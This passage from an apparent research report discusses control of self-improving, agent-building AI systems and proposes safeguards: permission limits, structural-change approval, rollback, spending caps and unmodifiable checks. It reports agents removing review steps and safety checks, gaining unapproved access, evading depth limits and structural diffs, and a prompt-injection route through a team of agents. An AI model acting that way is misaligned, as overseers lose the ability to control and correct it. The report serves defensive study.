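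| The models' weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

In the one exception, the hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing which past version to build on. At first, this rule chose at random. Averaged over two tasks, the system scored 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 when it could edit the rule, and 0.532 with a fixed rule written by people. None of the differences was significant, so preventing the system from editing the rule did not measurably lower its score.

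### How hard control is likely to be

People may be able to keep control because most current builder agents produce ordinary code, don't change the models' weights, and stop after one level of building. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) argues that people can observe every part of such a system and that changing only the scaffold seems to have limits. The hyperagents' progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

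Redesigning the system around a model can greatly change what the model does, even if its weights stay fixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of 200 software tasks with the Darwin Gödel Machine's original scaffold and 59.5% with an evolved one, and AFlow's ensemble removed most of a model's refusals. Fixed weights still make oversight easier, because every change is in code or text that a person can read.

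That advantage is already disappearing in some systems. *SIA* (2026) updates both the scaffold and the weights, and *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* acknowledges that observation alone is inadequate for such systems. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe as they trained on tasks they wrote themselves, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its rate before it trained on its own tasks.

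The limit of one level also matters less when a builder edits itself. A hyperagent never adds further levels of builders, but after 100 rounds its code may have been edited many times, each time by an earlier version of itself.

One reason to doubt that people can keep control is the volume of generated code. A single edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine added more than a hundred lines to one tool. But the system produced 80 new versions in two weeks, or about six a day, which one engineer could review. Volume is a much bigger problem for MAS², where the number of designs grows with the number of questions.

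Unapproved repairs are harder to justify because they can remove a safeguard that a reviewer relied on. Agents can also gain authority without any person deciding that they should have it. A builder with access to a company's files and email might give every agent it creates the same access, because that makes the program more likely to run.

How much control people keep over a system that agents design depends on how it is built and run. People can probably keep control if an agent designs the system once, a person reviews the design, and the system then runs unchanged in a restricted environment. They have much less control when agents write a new system for each question, repair it during the run and give it access to real accounts.

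### The wider argument about AI that builds AI

These builders are a small part of the broader use of AI to develop better AI. In its November 2026 *Technical primer*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines AI R&D automation as the growing delegation of research work to AI systems. It uses "recursive self-improvement" for the complete automation of that work, with no human intervention. Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor the hyperagents meet this second definition, since people chose their tasks, models and budgets.

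AISI is mainly concerned that if automated research accelerates, new capabilities could arrive faster than people can measure them, assess their risks and test protections. It also points out that as AI does more of the work, each generation of AI shapes the next one more. Writing about their own approach, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that self-improving systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them, and that safeguards such as sandboxes may become infeasible as the systems grow more capable.

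Experts disagree about how likely such an acceleration is. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) reports no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off, but concludes that the extreme scenarios are plausible enough to justify preparing now.

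CSET says new evidence may not settle the argument because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works. The hyperagents' plateau, for example, could mean that better scaffolds can improve a fixed model only so far, or, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest, that the system ran out of useful feedback from a fixed set of tasks. CSET adds that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

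Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported the British prime minister's warning that recursive self-improvement could remove humans from the loop, and his call for an urgent international agreement. Such an agreement would have to define what it covers. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. This distinction is difficult to draw for systems that build agents, because a tool that rewrites prompts and a system that rewrites its own improvement procedure may both look like ordinary software engineering.

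### Permissions that cannot grow

An agent should never be able to give another agent more access than it has itself. That rule alone is too loose, because a builder often needs broad access that its creations don't. The builder of the opera house system may have to run code, for example, while the reader only has to open web pages. A stricter rule is

$$P_{\text{new}} \subseteq P_{\text{builder}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

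where $P_{\text{new}}$ is the set of things the new agent may do, $P_{\text{builder}}$ is what its builder may do, and $P_{\text{task}}$ is what the user has allowed for this task. The software that starts the agents has to enforce this rule.

Such limits are particularly useful when a builder brings in code from outside. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples. Even with an explicit instruction to assess safety first, it refused only 69.0%. A permission limit doesn't depend on the model detecting the malicious code, since a tool with no access to the user's files can't leak them.

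Even when each agent stays within its own permissions, a team can do things that no single agent could. Suppose a reader agent opens a web page that contains a hidden instruction to email the user's documents to a stranger. The reader agent can't send email, but it passes the page's text to an answerer agent that can. The software therefore has to limit the whole team's access, for instance by never combining private documents, untrusted web pages and outgoing email in one run.

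Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their agents in isolated containers with limited network access and found no harmful behaviour. This result is weak evidence that restricted permissions prevent harm, because the agents worked only on coding tests and had little reason or opportunity to cause harm.

### Approval of structural changes

A person can't approve every retry or change of wording, so a practical rule would require approval only for structural changes, such as a new tool, a new agent or the removal of a check. Software could compare the old and new designs and pause the run when the structure changes.

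The comparison has to cover more than the four parts of a MAS² design, because those parts leave out the order of events. When the corrector cut both reviewing steps, it edited only the code that calls the agents. The reviewers could remain on the agent list even though the program no longer used them. Comparing the lists would then show no change, so the software also has to check which agents the program calls.

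Approval also depends on the reviewer recognising a dangerous change. AFlow's design of three attempts and an ensemble would probably have passed most reviews, since this is a standard way to improve accuracy. Reviewers would do better if they saw safety test results alongside the new code. Waiting an hour for approval is reasonable when a company will use the agent for months, but not when a customer is waiting for an answer. In that case, the system could fall back on its last approved design or hand the customer to a person.

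### Version history and rollback

Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept every archived version of their agent, with its code changes and test results, so that they could return to an earlier one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also logged the prompts, tool calls and failures, and published the logs. These records make faults much easier to trace.

The hyperagents used such records themselves. In one run, the paper-reviewing agent began to accept 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent compared this with its notes on generation 64, which had accepted 53% of papers with 61% accuracy. It attributed the drop to wording from generation 65 that told the reviewer to be "critical yet fair", and wrote stricter criteria. This diagnosis is plausible, but it comes from the agent itself. An independent check would change only that wording and rerun the test.

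Restoring an earlier version of the code doesn't undo what the newer version has already done. The system can't recall an email it has sent, and the builder has to restore the collected evidence separately. Asking for confirmation before taking actions with lasting effects is safer.

Bad changes can also carry over into later versions, because each new version starts from the code of an earlier one. A rollback therefore has to remove every version that inherited the change, along with any recommendation of it in shared memory.

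### Spending and depth limits

If every agent can create others, the number of agents grows quickly. With up to $b$ new agents per agent and $d$ levels below the first, the total can reach

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$$

If each agent creates five others ($b = 5$), the system has 6 agents with one level of created agents, 31 with two and 156 with three. If each agent gets its own budget of $1, a three-level system can spend $156. A shared budget keeps the total at $1 because each new agent's money comes out of the budget of the agent that created it.

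Spending can grow even when a system has a budget or a limit on rounds. The hyperagents had a fixed number of rounds, but an evolved agent could make more model calls in each round until it reached a time limit. In MAS², exceeding the budget starts the corrector, another agent that costs money. A firm spending limit would end the run and return whatever the system had found so far.

Depth limits are easy to enforce when one program starts all the agents. They are harder to enforce if an agent can run arbitrary code, because it could call a model directly and create an agent that nobody has counted. Routing every model call through one controlled service prevents this. An agent that stays within all of these limits can still take a harmful action, such as deleting the wrong file.

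### Checks the builders cannot edit

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent that edits its own harness may remove the safety restrictions in it. The paper's system therefore keeps all its safeguards in parts that the agent can't modify. The safeguards include a sandbox, a scan of test runs for reward gaming, and a check that rejects edits to anything except the harness. The paper recommends keeping the same separation in real use and reviewing the evolved code before deployment. Given the case of the missing markers, the logs should also be kept where the agent can't modify them, and the software that runs the tools should write them.

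A protected check can also decide whether to adopt a new version. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes this as the usual practice: a verifier runs tests before it accepts an update. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* suggests including safety tests, so that an unsafe version is never used to write the next one. The results from *AgentBreeder* suggest that this could work if the tests include ordinary requests as well as harmful ones, since a system that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests.

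The check should compare each new version with the original system as well as with the previous version. If it compares only with the previous version and allows a two-point drop per round because the scores are noisy, a system could lose 40 points over 20 rounds without failing. Comparing with the original would catch the decline early.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose going further by adding an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it, but they mention this only as an idea to explore and didn't build it. It would give people a reliable way to stop a self-editing builder, but it could react only to problems that its tests detect. If those tests had covered only coding accuracy, it would not have stopped AFlow's unsafe workflow.
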